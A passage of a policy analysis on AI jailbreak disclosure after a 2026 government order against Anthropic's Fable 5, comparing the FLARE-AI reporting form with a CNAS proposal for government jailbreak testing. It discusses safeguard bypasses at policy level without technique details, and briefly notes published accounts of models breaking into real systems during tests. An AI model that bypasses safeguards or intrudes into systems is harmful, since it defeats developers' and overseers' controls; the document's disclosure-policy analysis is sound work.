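### Did the crackdown discourage later disclosure?

Within days of the order, several experts predicted that it would have a chilling effect, but nobody appears to have measured one. Security researchers told Axios that developers might remove abilities that defenders rely on, for fear of punishment. They also worried that the government was creating unwritten rules for security research on AI. Linthicum expected OpenAI to hesitate before releasing its next model.

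They also predicted different things. A developer might build a less capable model, share less with officials or delay a release, while a finder might not report a jailbreak at all. Only the finder's choice would directly reduce the number of reports, and Axios does not describe anyone who had withheld one.

In the following months, companies shared more with the government in some respects. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to officials and limited its first release at their request. Anthropic promised earlier access to its models and faster notice of significant jailbreaks, and opened a public channel for reports about Fable 5. That summer, both companies published accounts of models breaking into real systems during tests.

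This counts against the simplest version of Murphy's prediction, but it doesn't show that trust survived. Anthropic made its promises on the day the government lifted the controls, and OpenAI made its decision while Anthropic's models were still under restriction. Companies may tell officials what they have agreed to and become more careful about everything else. Developers could help settle the question by publishing how many jailbreak reports they received each month before and after June, and how many came from partners, but the figures would not include finders who decided to say nothing.

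### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

*FLARE-AI* addresses a more basic problem: finders often don't know where to send a report. The paper compares 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Their forms have between seven and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, which matters to an employee whose company doesn't want to disclose a flaw. The paper also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when a flaw could plausibly affect both.

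The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which questions come next. A yes to the third stops the report and directs the user to specialist authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

The form requires only six items: an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the date. Contact details are optional. Optional questions can bring the form to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence files, and whether the reporter has published the finding or plans to. Developers wanted to know exactly how the reporter had accessed the model, since the same model may behave differently on a website, through a developer's interface or inside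 another firm's product.

The software then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' systems can read. If the reporter has named a model, the software suggests its developer and other suitable recipients. The reporter can choose from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases, and the software sends the report to those chosen. The reporter can also download the file without sending it to anyone.

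The team tested the design between June and August 2025 by consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, CERT/CC and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Their comments led to changes such as an "unknown" option for questions they couldn't answer. People also found the phrase "real-world" incident confusing, so the form now refers to harm that has already occurred.

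These trials are good evidence that the form is usable, but they cannot show that it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The paper leaves both questions to future research. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is listed among the organisations consulted, although both host other developers' models and have found jailbreaks in them.

The team acknowledges that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. But every recipient still holds a copy. If Amazon had sent its June report to 20 organisations, a leak at any one of them could have exposed the technique while Fable 5 was still vulnerable. For a serious jailbreak, it would be safer to send full details only to the affected developers and one coordinator at first.

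### CNAS: a standing process in government

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for jailbreaks. They would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently had the advantage. When a new report arrived, the specialists would:

1. reproduce the jailbreak and try variations of it
2. test it on other developers' models
3. assess its severity
4. share the results across the government
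5. authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the danger.

Officials would then choose a response proportionate to the risk. CNAS says the process "would not make decisions for the government" and would only give it a reliable assessment.

The second step is particularly valuable because a developer has commercial reasons to avoid testing a rival's model or to publish only the results that suit it. In its proposal, CNAS describes sharing information within the government but doesn't say when the developer would receive the report or what would happen if a finder wanted to publish and officials said no.

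### The Amazon case under each proposal

If Amazon's researchers had used FLARE-AI on June 10, they would have stated that the flaw had caused no harm but that someone could misuse it. They would have named Fable 5, attached their prompts and explained how to reproduce the results. The software would have suggested Anthropic as a recipient. If Amazon had agreed, Anthropic would have had a dated, written report before the government called, and its later complaint about "verbal evidence" would have been much weaker. There would also be less dispute about when Anthropic learned of the bypass.

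But Amazon could have removed Anthropic from the list, and Jassy could still have raised the matter on a call with officials. FLARE-AI helps finders reach more people, but it cannot make them report. It records the finder's own estimate of severity, which an interested party could exaggerate. The paper's sample report appears to include a field for the reporter's relationship to the system, filled in as "independent observer". Making that field mandatory could oblige a company in Amazon's position to declare that it was an investor, host and competitor.

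Under CNAS's process, the White House would have sent Jassy's report to CAISI and the NSA. Their specialists could have tried the technique on GPT-5.5 and other models instead of relying on Anthropic's comparison. With access to Mythos 5, they could also have checked whether the bypass let Fable 5 find flaws that weaker models missed.

| Decision in June 2026 | With FLARE-AI | With CNAS's process | Still political? |
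|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic gets written evidence | Immediately, if Amazon includes it | Not specified | No |
| Whether other models give the same help | Amazon can list other affected models | Government specialists test them | No |
| How severe the bypass is | Amazon gives its own estimate | CAISI and the NSA assess it | Partly |
| Whether Fable 5 stays online during testing | No change | No default rule | Yes |
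| Whether to patch, restrict or withdraw it | No change | Officials receive an assessment first | Yes |
| Whether to use export controls | No change | No change | Yes |

The fourth decision might have caused the same argument as in June. If testing took a week, some officials would probably have wanted the model offline until the tests were finished, and Anthropic would have wanted to keep selling it. CNAS sets no deadline for the tests and does not say what should happen in the meantime.

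A low severity rating would have made a worldwide shutdown harder to justify but might not have prevented it, because officials were already concerned about foreign access to Mythos, and assessing one jailbreak would not have resolved those concerns. If the government based the order on its own evaluation, as export control chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress, CNAS's process would have helped mainly by making that evaluation more thorough.

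### When an intake office becomes a licensing office

An office that receives jailbreak reports could gradually gain the power to decide which models stay on sale. Every advanced model can be jailbroken, so there will always be another report. If officials can suspend a model while they study each report, the developer effectively needs their continuing permission to offer it, even if no law requires a licence.

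The June events make this a practical concern. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was already "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not dare to cross the White House. An administration official said any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the administration was unlikely to extend the export restrictions to other developers. An office with that much discretion could treat two companies differently for the same kind of flaw.

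CNAS tries to avoid this by separating the assessment from the decision, but the separation would be weak in practice because the department that issued the June order also runs CAISI. Partners might also report less if they thought a routine finding could lead to the shutdown of a product they sell. Axios also questions whether the administration still has enough cybersecurity staff after several departures from the White House and the sidelining of CISA. A slow review would be especially harmful if models had to stay offline until it finished.

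Congress could reduce the risk by setting deadlines for the tests, giving the developer a right to see the evidence, and letting a model stay online unless the assessed severity reached a published threshold. Anthropic has asked for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all leading developers. It has a conflict of interest here too, since an established developer may find such rules easier to comply with than a new competitor would. In October 2025, long before anyone at Amazon tested Fable 5, Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulation to gain that kind of advantage.
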